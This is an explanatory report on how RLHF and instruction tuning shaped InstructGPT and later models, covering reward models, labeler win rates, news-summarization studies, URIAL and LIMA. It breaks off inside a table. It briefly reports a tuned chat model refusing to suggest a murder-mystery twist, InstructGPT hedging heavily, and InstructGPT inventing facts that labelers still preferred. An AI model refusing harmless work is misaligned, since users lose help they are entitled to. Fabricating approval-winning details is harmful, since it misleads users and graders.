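OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, and how well they responded to delicate prompts. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model, which was trained only on demonstrations. Labelers had to write prompts to train that version, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions.

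The labelers then wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the SFT model on these demonstrations. For another set of 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between 4 and 9 outputs from best to worst. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, because a labeler who reads nine outputs once each can produce 36 pairwise comparisons.

The team trained the reward model on these pairs with the same loss as in the 2020 summarization work, averaged over all the pairs for a prompt. They kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training because the reward model overfitted after a single pass when they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset. The same output could appear in up to eight pairs. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the largest InstructGPT, because training one with 175 billion was unstable. Only differences between scores affect the loss,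 so they shifted the scale to make the labelers' demonstrations average zero. A positive score is therefore higher than that of a typical demonstration.

In the last stage, PPO trained the model on 31,000 customer prompts, with about eight attempts at each. The KL penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the 2020 summaries.

This training damaged other abilities. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 69.8 out of 100 with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the PPO model scored 52.0. On French-to-English translation the score fell from 39.9 to 26.6. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a term to the objective:

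objective = reward − KL penalty + γ × log probability of ordinary pretraining text

With γ set to 27.8, the model had to keep predicting web text well while it learned to please labelers. The reading score recovered fully, to 69.9, and the translation score recovered mostly, to 36.8. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. Labelers liked the models with and without the extra web-text term about equally. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the version with the term.

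Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining. OpenAI concluded that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, which is consistent with the best-of-N results on summaries. The models customers then received were trained on the same feedback data with a slightly different method, so customers' experience with them is not direct evidence about PPO.

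Recent comparisons of base models with their tuned versions give mixed results, and they test knowledge and mathematics rather than how well models follow instructions. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of statistical knowledge about the world, each tuned model did at least as well as its base model, although all of them did poorly. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that the tuned version of Llama 3 70B performed 32.7% worse than the base version on school mathematics problems posed without worked examples. However, the base models in that study used a decoding method that brings out step-by-step reasoning. Both studies compare base models with models that had gone through all later training, so neither isolates the effect of preference training.

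### How much each step added

On customers' prompts, labelers liked the PPO models' outputs best, followed by those of the SFT model, GPT-3 with a crafted few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. Two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 to find the crafted prompt, and the team kept the one that earned the highest score from the reward model.

The paper charts how often each model beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and InstructGPT did so 73.4% of the time. The table compares InstructGPT directly with the other models. Every model in it has 175 billion parameters, and the last column converts the win rate to log-odds, where a 1-point lead means a 73% preference.

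| InstructGPT's opponent | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT | InstructGPT's lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 tuned on the T0 task collection | 79% | 1.32 |
| GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN task collection | 78% | 1.27 |
| SFT model | 73.4% | 1.02 |
| GPT-3 with the crafted prompt | 71% | 0.90 |

The crafted prompt cut InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 by nearly half, from 1.73 to 0.90, without changing any parameters.

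The other half is harder to divide between demonstrations and preference training, because the margins of error (2 points for the SFT comparison and 4 for the prompted one) are wide enough to reverse the order of the SFT model and the prompted GPT-3. The table puts the SFT model slightly lower, which would give demonstrations no credit, but the paper ranks the SFT model higher.

The FLAN model allows another estimate. Labelers rated it about level with the prompted GPT-3, and it won 29.8% of its comparisons with the SFT model, which puts it 0.86 behind. If the prompted GPT-3 would have done about as well against the SFT model, demonstrations and preference training added nearly equal amounts, 0.86 and 1.02. On these figures, the prompt accounts for about half of the whole improvement, preference training for between a quarter and a half, and demonstrations for at most a quarter.

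These shares are rough, because the win rates do not add up as the formula assumes. The SFT model's lead over the FLAN model and InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model sum to 1.87, which predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won 78%. The earlier estimate of how WebGPT's SFT model would have done against its demonstrators relies on the same assumption.

The shares also depend on counting the prompt's effect first, because it overlaps with the effect of the demonstrations. Comparing the SFT model with plain GPT-3 instead would attribute most of the improvement from the prompt to the demonstrations.

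Nor does the 73.4% measure the effect of preference training alone:

- PPO did not start from the SFT model that served as the baseline. It started from one that had made 2 passes through the demonstrations instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in.
- Labelers had written 89% of the prompts for the demonstrations, while PPO practised entirely on customers' prompts, the kind used in the test.
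- Demonstrations for the labelers' own prompts were short, with a median of 18 tokens, compared with 39 for customers' prompts. The SFT model probably learned to be brief, and the paper does not correct its win rates for length as Stiennon and colleagues did.

The team helped the SFT baseline by choosing among its versions by reward-model score, but a model trained on demonstrations for customers' own prompts would have been a stronger baseline. Some of the improvement from the last step should therefore be attributed to more relevant prompts and perhaps to longer answers.

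The choice of tasks also explains much of InstructGPT's lead over the models tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. The team trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. The SFT model, trained on some 13,000 demonstrations with no preference training, beat both of these models at least 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that academic datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these two made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

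The paper's best-known result is that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The chart behind this claim scores both models against the large SFT model. The result is striking for the procedure as a whole, but it combines the effects of demonstrations and preferences, and GPT-3 is easy to beat because it often ignores the request. The 2020 summarization result is better evidence for preference training because the preference-trained model there beat a model ten times larger that had already had SFT.

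### Graded by approval

InstructGPT learned from labelers' choices, and labelers then graded it, so a high win rate might show only that it learned to produce text labelers prefer. It might have learned the quirks of 40 people, or to produce text that people in general approve of for bad reasons, as they did with the copied sentences in 2019.

OpenAI made its evaluation of InstructGPT slightly less circular by changing the labelers' instructions. It told them to prioritize helpfulness when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so they did not grade the model by exactly the standard it was trained on.

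The team also hired new labelers from the same two suppliers. These labelers had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. In another experiment, the team divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

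These checks make it very unlikely that InstructGPT won by learning individual labelers' quirks, but they can't rule out a taste that all the labelers shared. Both groups were paid contractors judging responses to other people's requests, and the original labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Gwern's complaint that preference data capture mass popularity applies equally to both groups.

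Most test prompts came from people using an instruction-following model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, such as half-finished lists and story openings. The results were similar, although the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse. InstructGPT's advantage was evidently not limited to prompts phrased as instructions. But people still chose the winner, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether their approval was a good guide to quality.

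Explicit constraints are a better test of that, because anyone can check whether a response obeys an instruction such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." Labelers judged that InstructGPT obeyed such constraints more often than GPT-3 and was less likely to miss the task altogether. Although these are still labelers' judgements, they depend little on taste. They show that labelers were rewarding a real improvement in following instructions, but they don't measure the quality of the prose. InstructGPT did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

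Labelers also checked for invented facts in closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a document, where the response should contain only information from the prompt. OpenAI reports this check by training stage, along with two others, combining models of different sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with invented facts in closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
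| Responses appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The paper reports that InstructGPT invented facts at a rate of 21%, which it describes as half of GPT-3's. The SFT model, which was fine-tuned on demonstrations but had no preference training, invented facts less than half as often as InstructGPT. Yet across all kinds of prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model nearly three times in four. Labelers can therefore prefer a model that invents facts more often, even when they are trained and told to put truthfulness first.

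The shopping list shows how this can happen. The labeler's demonstration only named the ingredients. InstructGPT produced a tidy list with quantities, including 8 zucchini and a pound of ground beef, although the recipe gave no amount for either. The list looks more helpful than the demonstration, but a shopper couldn't know that the model had made up the numbers.

The SFT model may also have avoided errors by saying less. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that includes common myths. When the prompt included six sample questions and answers, an automatic grader judged 51.5% of the largest SFT model's answers to be true, but only 27.1% to be both true and informative. For the largest PPO model without the pretraining term, both figures were about 75%.

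Of these checks, TruthfulQA gives the strongest evidence for preference training, because demonstrations alone did not improve the score in the table and the graders assessed truth rather than preference. But the paper acknowledges that the automatic grader exaggerated the PPO models' gains, and human graders found an improvement that the paper calls small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

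### What kind of writing won

Labelers classified 45.6% of a large sample of customers' prompts as requests to generate text and 11.2% as brainstorming, so about 57% asked for new text or ideas. The paper's example prompts include advertisements, replies to emails, rap lyrics about a news story, and a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. InstructGPT's win rates are therefore largely judgements of writing, much more so than those for the Reddit summaries. The paper does not give separate win rates for different kinds of request, so InstructGPT may have won by more on emails than on stories.

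The grading instructions called for clear language and discouraged long or rambling answers, but did not mention voice, originality or rhythm. In borderline cases, labelers were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That standard makes sense for an email or a set of instructions but is odd for a story, and it favours the polite, even tone that critics of preference training complain about.

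The paper's samples show both the improvement and its limits. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 listed three other stories that someone might write. InstructGPT wrote a story, which is a huge improvement for a customer who wanted one. The story is still weak fiction. The frog first lands in an ancient city, where she crosses the Roman forum, and the narration is full of stock phrases about magic and beauty.

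Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 replied that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT first said that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed factors such as the size of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin, and only at the end suggested that the pumpkin might break. If the researchers are right, preference training taught the model what they had asked for, and different instructions could have taught it to answer directly.

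InstructGPT could also pad a simple answer. One prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. The labeler's demonstration was a 14-word sentence about running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom. GPT-3 produced three more definitions, each followed by the same request. InstructGPT's answer was 55 words long. It repeated the prompt's definition, then described how a woman called Lori stumbled on the perfect job in marketing at a company she truly loves. InstructGPT followed the instruction, which GPT-3 did not, but the labeler's sentence is better.

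## News summaries and the quality of the human yardstick

OpenAI ran the main evaluation of InstructGPT itself. Researchers at Stanford and Columbia then tested the instruct models that OpenAI sold to customers. Their paper, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), examined how model size, examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning affect news summarization, a task that other groups had studied for years. They use "instruction tuning" to mean further training on many tasks phrased as requests, whether by SFT or by reinforcement learning. They concluded that instruction tuning mattered most and size much less. Their ratings also suggest that a few examples in the prompt can replace much of the tuning, but only if the examples are good.

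### Ten models on the same articles

The ten models were three sizes of plain GPT-3, three instruct models from OpenAI, and one model each from Meta, Tsinghua University, Cohere and Anthropic. The team drew 100 articles from each of two standard news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, the second of which consists of BBC news. They prompted the models for three-sentence summaries of the CNN/DailyMail articles and one-sentence summaries of the XSUM articles. OpenAI's six models wrote summaries both with and without five worked examples in the prompt, while the other four wrote them only with the examples. The team also included Pegasus and BRIO, two smaller models fine-tuned for summarization.

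Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each summary. They judged faithfulness (whether the article supports the summary) as yes or no, and scored coherence (whether the sentences fit together) and relevance (whether the summary has the important content) from 1 to 5. The researchers left out fluency because nearly all the models wrote fluently. As with the Reddit summaries, nobody rated whether the prose was lively or distinctive.

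The table gives average ratings for some of the systems. A faithfulness of 0.76 means that 76% of the answers were yes.

| System | CNN/DailyMail faithfulness | CNN/DailyMail coherence | CNN/DailyMail relevance | XSUM faithfulness | XSUM coherence | XSUM relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, no examples | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| GPT-3 175B, five examples | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 | 0.69 | 4.69 | 4.03 |
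| Smallest instruct model (350M), no examples | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 3.90 | 3.87 |
| Largest instruct model, no examples | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Largest instruct model, five examples | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Dataset references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

With no examples in the prompt, the smallest instruct model scored 4.02 for coherence on CNN/DailyMail, while a plain GPT-3 with 500 times as many parameters scored 2.65. GPT-3 scored poorly largely because it often did not follow the request. Given an article about a £140,000 Hermès handbag, it wrote three sentences of summary and then added the question "What is the main idea of the article?" It also wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world.

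The largest instruct model wrote three accurate sentences and stopped. The sentences are clumsy, with the first beginning "The article discusses" and the third "The article also discusses". GPT-3's summary has a livelier detail, that the same money would buy an Aston Martin. In this example, the instruct model's summary is better because it is accurate and does what the prompt asked, not because of its prose.

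### What five examples can replace

On CNN/DailyMail, the prompt closed most of the gap in coherence between plain GPT-3 and the largest instruct model:

gap without examples = 4.15 − 2.65 = 1.50
gain from five examples = 3.95 − 2.65 = 1.30
share of the gap closed = 1.30 / 1.50 = 87%

The result is nearly the same for the smaller models. Five examples closed 86% of the gap between the two models with 350 million parameters and 85% of the gap between the two with 6.7 billion. For the largest pair, they also closed 76% of the gap in relevance and all of the gap in faithfulness.

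These shares are larger than the half or so that the crafted prompt contributed in OpenAI's own evaluation of InstructGPT. This makes sense, because five examples of one fixed task guide a model much better than a general prompt that has to serve every kind of customer request. But someone has to find those examples, and they have to fit in the prompt, which limited the team to example articles of 50 to 150 tokens. An instruct model that needs no examples is therefore more convenient, even where a prompted base model can match it.

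When the prompt includes examples, tuning seems to add little on CNN/DailyMail. Anthropic's model is the only one from outside OpenAI that the team lists as instruction-tuned, citing Anthropic's paper on RLHF. With five examples, it scored 3.88 for coherence and 4.33 for relevance, slightly below plain GPT-3 on both. But it was smaller than GPT-3, with 52 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its tuning.

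On XSUM, the examples made both models' summaries more coherent but less faithful. Plain GPT-3's faithfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.69, while its coherence rose to 4.69, above the 4.41 that the largest instruct model scored without examples. With the examples, the instruct model's coherence rose to 4.83 and its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. Since faithfulness fell in both models, the examples themselves were probably at fault.

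### Bullet points and opening sentences

The examples came from the datasets, whose summaries are poor. XSUM's compilers used the bold sentence or sentences that open each BBC article as its summary and removed them from the article. If a name or number appears only in the opening, nothing in the remaining text supports it. Workers judged these reference summaries faithful only 37% of the time. A model given five such pairs can easily learn to include facts that aren't in the article. Pegasus, which was trained on far more of them, produced faithful summaries only 57% of the time.

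The CNN/DailyMail references have a different problem. They began as bullet points displayed alongside the article, and the dataset runs them together as a paragraph. The reference for the handbag story opens with "Rare tote" and mentions Hermès only in its last sentence, without saying what the brand has to do with the bag. The dataset's references averaged 3.20 for coherence. Every system that had five examples in the prompt scored higher, including the smallest plain GPT-3, at 3.73.

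Beating references like these is therefore weak evidence that a model beats humans. GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, given five examples but no SFT or preference training, outscored the CNN/DailyMail references on all three scales. People wrote those references as bullet points for a web page, not as paragraphs that could replace the article. OpenAI's 2019 experiment used the same dataset for its news summaries, so its model's 84% win rate there is even less impressive than the copying alone would suggest.

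Pegasus complicates Meta's argument that a model trained by imitation cannot write better than the people it imitates. Its developers fine-tuned it on references like these, yet it outscored them on every scale in both datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, its coherence was 3.93, against 3.20 for the references. This does not refute Meta's argument, which concerns the best annotator rather than the average one. But a model that imitates uneven writers can evidently avoid many of their individual mistakes, so imitation may also provide some of what looks like an advantage of preference training over human references.

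Bad references also distort automatic scoring. Zhang and colleagues ranked the systems by ROUGE, which counts overlap with the reference, and compared this with the workers' ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was 0.72 for relevance on CNN/DailyMail but −0.27 for faithfulness on XSUM, so systems with higher ROUGE scores on XSUM tended to be rated less faithful. When the team recalculated ROUGE with better human summaries as references, it agreed much more with the workers' rankings.

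The Reddit references from the 2020 experiment are different because the person who wrote each post also wrote its summary for other readers. A model that beat one of these references beat a genuine attempt at the task, though a hasty one by a writer who already knew the story. The 2020 results don't show how the models would have compared with someone paid to write good summaries.

### Against paid writers

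Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for news. They hired six freelance writers on Upwork who had experience with blog posts, landing pages or product descriptions, choosing them based on the quality of five trial summaries. They asked the writers to summarize each article in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter, and paid them $4 per article, which took 12 to 15 minutes.

Mechanical Turk workers rated the writers' summaries 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance. The largest instruct model's summaries averaged 4.26 and 4.40, and were slightly more faithful (0.98 against 0.93). These ratings are not quite comparable, because the model's come from the earlier test, which had different length instructions and used XSUM articles missing their opening sentences.

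A blind comparison of 100 pairs of summaries was fairer. To keep length from deciding the result, the researchers asked the model for only 25 words. It always wrote more than requested, so its summaries averaged 52 words, close to the writers' average of 53. Six judges, one of whom had also written summaries for the study, chose the better summary in each pair or called a tie. Overall, they liked the model's and the writers' summaries equally.

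The model copied longer stretches of text from the articles than the writers did, averaging 12.1 words against 2.07. In ten pairs of summaries that the researchers examined by hand, the writers never copied a whole sentence, while the model sometimes did. The judges found the writers' summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time, although the researchers had expected paraphrase to fit more information into the same space.

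The result was even, but the judges often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.32 on which summary was more informative, but only 0.07 on which was better overall. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as each judge having a stable preference for one style or the other, but some of it may be noise. The judge who had also been a writer chose the model 57% of the time, and someone choosing at random would be at least that far from an even split in about one in five sets of 100 pairs.

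If the preferences are stable, though, they support Gwern's complaint about pooled choices. Opposed preferences cancel out, so a reward model would give the two styles about the same score. Preference training on such data would not teach a model to paraphrase, even if half the readers strongly wanted it to.

The judge who had also been a writer paraphrased heavily in their own summaries but leaned towards the model's copied wording when judging. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on choices could have an advantage, since the model learns from what people like to read rather than from how they write. This could equally be a weakness, because if people pay less attention when they judge than when they write, a model trained on their choices will learn habits that those people would avoid in their own work.

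Later comparisons favor models more, but they raise the same doubts about the judges. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work by Pu and colleagues in which judges preferred model summaries to those of freelance writers up to 84% of the time. In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), annotators compared models' summaries with hybrid versions that combined model and human work. They preferred the models' summaries overall, even though they found the hybrids more accurate and freer of irrelevant material. The hybrids were shorter, which may have counted against them.

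The news summary results show that by 2023 a tuned model could match competent paid writers on a short, practical piece of writing, as judged by readers who disagreed about what they preferred. This is a much more modest claim than saying the model beat humans, but it is better supported than any claim based on comparisons with the datasets' reference summaries.

### How OpenAI trained the models it sold

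Zhang and colleagues had to infer details of OpenAI's instruct models from their names. They offered three possible reasons for the largest model's success: better training data, training on many different tasks, and learning from human feedback. They did not test any of these. Learning from human feedback, in its usual form, looks less likely now that more is known about how the model was trained.

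When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it promised to describe the training method of its deployed models in a later publication. A brief description appeared in the company's index of its models, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* reproduces in an appendix. According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI used PPO and a reward model trained on comparisons only for the next version, text-davinci-003.

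The largest instruct model in the news study is labeled "davinci v2", which, judging by its name, is text-davinci-002. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) lists OpenAI's smaller instruct models as supervised too. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* draws the same contrast between the two davinci models. Scale worked with OpenAI on human feedback, but its article refers readers to OpenAI's index for details, so it adds little independent confirmation.

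The news study is therefore evidence for tuning of some kind, and not for RLHF. Human judgement still played a part, because labelers decided which outputs the model would imitate. FeedME used that judgement as a filter. If the model could imitate the selected outputs perfectly, a single round would change its probabilities like this:

new probability of a text ∝ old probability × chance that a labeler rates it 7 out of 7

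Suppose that 73% of labelers would give full marks to one summary and 27% would give them to another. FeedME's filter multiplies the odds of the first summary over the second by 2.7. At the optimum of the 2020 RLHF objective, the same split would multiply those odds by nearly half a billion. In theory, then, FeedME reduces variety far less. It also wastes information, because it discards a summary rated 6 just like one rated 1, and the model never learns what was wrong with either.

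Actual training need not follow the formula closely. After all, the LessWrong dispute about mode collapse started with the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002. It is also unclear which models wrote the outputs that labelers rated. If some came from a model trained with PPO, text-davinci-002 could have picked up some effects of RLHF by imitation.

These results can't separate the effect of the rated outputs from that of the demonstrations, because the study had no model trained on demonstrations alone. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) also reports that OpenAI built text-davinci-002, the instruct model in the largest pair, on code-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 whose training data included billions of lines of source code. Part of its lead over plain GPT-3 may therefore come from a better base model. This can't explain the whole result, because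 the smaller instruct models gained even more. Tuning raised coherence on CNN/DailyMail by 2.10 points at 350 million parameters and by 2.47 at 6.7 billion, compared with 1.50 for the largest pair.

### Small models before and after tuning

Two years later, Xu and colleagues found much less benefit from instruction tuning. They tested 19 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on 2,000 news articles. They included 500 BBC articles from early 2024 to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them. The 19 models comprised tuned and untuned versions of five models, plus nine others with no counterpart in the study.

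The researchers scored summaries with BertScore, which uses a language model to measure, from 0 to 100, how close a summary is in meaning to a reference summary. Zhang and colleagues had described faults in the usual references, so the researchers replaced those references with summaries by two large chat models. This brought BertScore's ranking of systems much closer to people's ratings of relevance, and the average Kendall's tau rose from 0.43 to between 0.73 and 0.74. A separate detector estimated the share of summaries that were consistent with the article.

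| Model | BertScore before tuning | BertScore after tuning | Consistent with article before tuning | Consistent with article after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 68.9 | 68.4 | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 71.4 | 71.4 | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 67.8 | 67.9 | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.2 | 72.2 | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.3 | 74.4 | 95.2% | 94.7% |

The Qwen2 and InternLM2 models summarized about equally well before and after tuning, while both Llama models improved by 10 points or more. Consistency fell in all five cases. However, the detector tends to score copied text higher. Pegasus, which often copies whole sentences, scored 99.9% on it but still missed key information. Some of the fall might come from tuned models rephrasing more, which would be a change of style with a small loss of accuracy.

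A small human evaluation supports the gain for the larger Llama model. Six annotators rated summaries of 20 articles for relevance from 1 to 5, and the model's average rose from 2.08 before tuning to 4.23 after. Xu and colleagues observed that the untuned Llama models included too many details and that tuning made their summaries more general. They did not have people rate any of the three pairs that stayed flat both before and after tuning.

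The test behind these flat results also hid one of the main benefits found in 2023. Xu and colleagues cut off each output at the first line break and removed incomplete sentences, so a base model that writes a good summary and then rambles looks as good as a tuned one that stops when the summary is done. GPT-3's handbag summary, for example, would have lost the stray question at the end, one of its most obvious faults. The reference summaries, however, were written by chat models and probably favoured models tuned to write like them, which makes the lack of improvement in three of the pairs more surprising.

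Newer base models may also gain less from tuning. The pretraining data for Qwen2 and InternLM2 might have included many more requests and summaries than GPT-3's did, which would leave less for tuning to add. The prompt can also matter as much as the tuning. On the 2024 BBC articles, the tuned 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored 68.6 when the prompt only asked for two sentences, and 60.3 when the prompt first told it that it was a helpful summary assistant.

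None of these five comparisons separates the effect of SFT from that of preference training. A flat score could mean that neither stage affected the quality of news summaries, or that one stage improved it and the other worsened it.

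## What prompts, demonstrations and pretraining supply on their own

Researchers have tested how much preference training contributes by leaving it out and seeing how close they can get with carefully written prompts, small sets of excellent demonstrations, or written comments. The evidence on pretraining is thinner and comes partly from developers' remarks. Most of these substitutes contain human preferences in some other form.

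### A prompt in the style of ChatGPT

Showing plain GPT-3 five example news summaries closed most of the gap in coherence between it and its instruct version, but only for that one task. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) looked for a prompt that would do the same for any request.

The researchers first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and noted where it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens on which the models differed most seldom carried the facts of the answer. They were often stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and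 "Remember", or belonged to apologies and refusals.

This method makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues from the chat model's words. If the mismatches were spread evenly, a base model writing by itself would depart from the chat model's answer after four or five tokens (1 / 0.223 = 4.5), but the mismatches cluster near the beginning, so it would depart sooner. Lin and colleagues call these changes superficial, but they are the kind critics of model prose complain about, such as the friendly opening and the closing reminder.

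This work produced a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three questions with example answers, totaling 1,011 tokens. The questions are about revenge on a friend who stole money, police interrogation, and renewable energy. The answers to the last two contain a greeting and a numbered list in which each item starts with a topic and a colon. GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The table shows the average of these five scores.

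| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Tuned version | How developers tuned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.16 | 4.34 | 4.36 | SFT and RLHF |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.70 | 4.69 | 4.60 | SFT and RLHF |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.58 | 4.38 | SFT |

URIAL matched or beat tuning on all three models. Human annotators agreed with the GPT-based judgements in 87.8% of paired comparisons, so the result doesn't rest only on automated scoring.

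But the style of the examples mattered a lot. With plainly written examples, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.42 on average, and its answers averaged 87 words, compared with 200 under URIAL. Lin and colleagues had modelled URIAL's example answers on those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which people found more appealing. They suspect that such models learned to write lists from a reward model trained on human feedback. If so, URIAL copies a result of preference training into the prompt by hand. It shows that a base model can adopt a style that has already been found, which is easier than finding one.

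The comparison also showed a drawback of tuning. The 70-billion-parameter chat model refused to suggest a good twist for a murder mystery, apparently to avoid harmful content.

### Where the prompt falls short

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4. It used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. On the first turn, the official tuned versions outscored URIAL for seven of the nine models. The exceptions were Llama 2 70B and the first Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used.

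The tuned version scored higher on the second turn in every comparison. GPT-4's base model fell from 7.96 on the first turn to 5.04 on the second, while the tuned GPT-4 scored about 9 on both. One reason is that URIAL's examples all end after a single answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

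MT-Bench includes a writing category, which gives a rare comparison of prompting and tuning on writing tasks:

| Model | Writing score with URIAL | Writing score of tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.20 | 9.05 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.13 | 8.70 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.10 | 9.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.60 | 9.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.75 | 8.85 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 7.98 | 9.40 |
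| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.60 | 9.70 |
| GPT-4 | 6.10 | 9.65 |

The averages are 7.55 for URIAL and 9.32 for the tuned models. Each score is based on only about ten conversations and includes the second turns, where URIAL is weakest. GPT-4 may also give higher scores to prose that resembles its own. Even so, by GPT-4's scores, tuning clearly improved these models' writing more than the prompt did. It is unknown how much of the difference comes from preference training, because the tuned models also had SFT, and Lin and colleagues list the tuned version of the first Mistral 7B as trained with SFT alone.

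A later prompting method, *RIDE* (2025), beat a tuned model on three datasets, but that model was the same SFT-only Mistral, so the result is not evidence against preference training.

Zhao and colleagues also tested why URIAL works. The examples seem to convey the style of an answer more than the link between a question and its answer. With the questions removed from the examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.94 on the first turn, against 6.99 with the full examples. When they paired each question with an answer from a different category, so that even the style was wrong, the score dropped to 4.13.

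The sampling settings accounted for much of the rest. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes its most probable token, and added a penalty for repeating words. With those settings and no examples, the same Mistral base model scored 6.61. Its scores fell at higher temperatures, while the tuned version did about equally well at every setting. A model at temperature 0 gives the same text each time, so a base model used this way loses the variety that Gwern values. URIAL lets a base model keep more of that variety with little loss in quality, since its scores stayed nearly level at all settings except the most random.

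Scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt, whereas SFT on examples from the same collection kept improving Mistral 7B v0.2 up to all 4,000. With up to 50 examples, prompting and SFT did equally well on Mistral's first turns. On Llama 3.1 8B, SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 demonstrations to match the best prompt. On second turns SFT was better for both models, although the SFT demonstrations also had only one turn.

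### A thousand good demonstrations

In *LIMA*, the best-known attempt to do without preference training, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used only SFT, training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories and poems, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an academic collection.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts, and could say that neither was significantly better. The paper's text gives wins and ties as one figure:

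| Opponent | LIMA's answer won or tied |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
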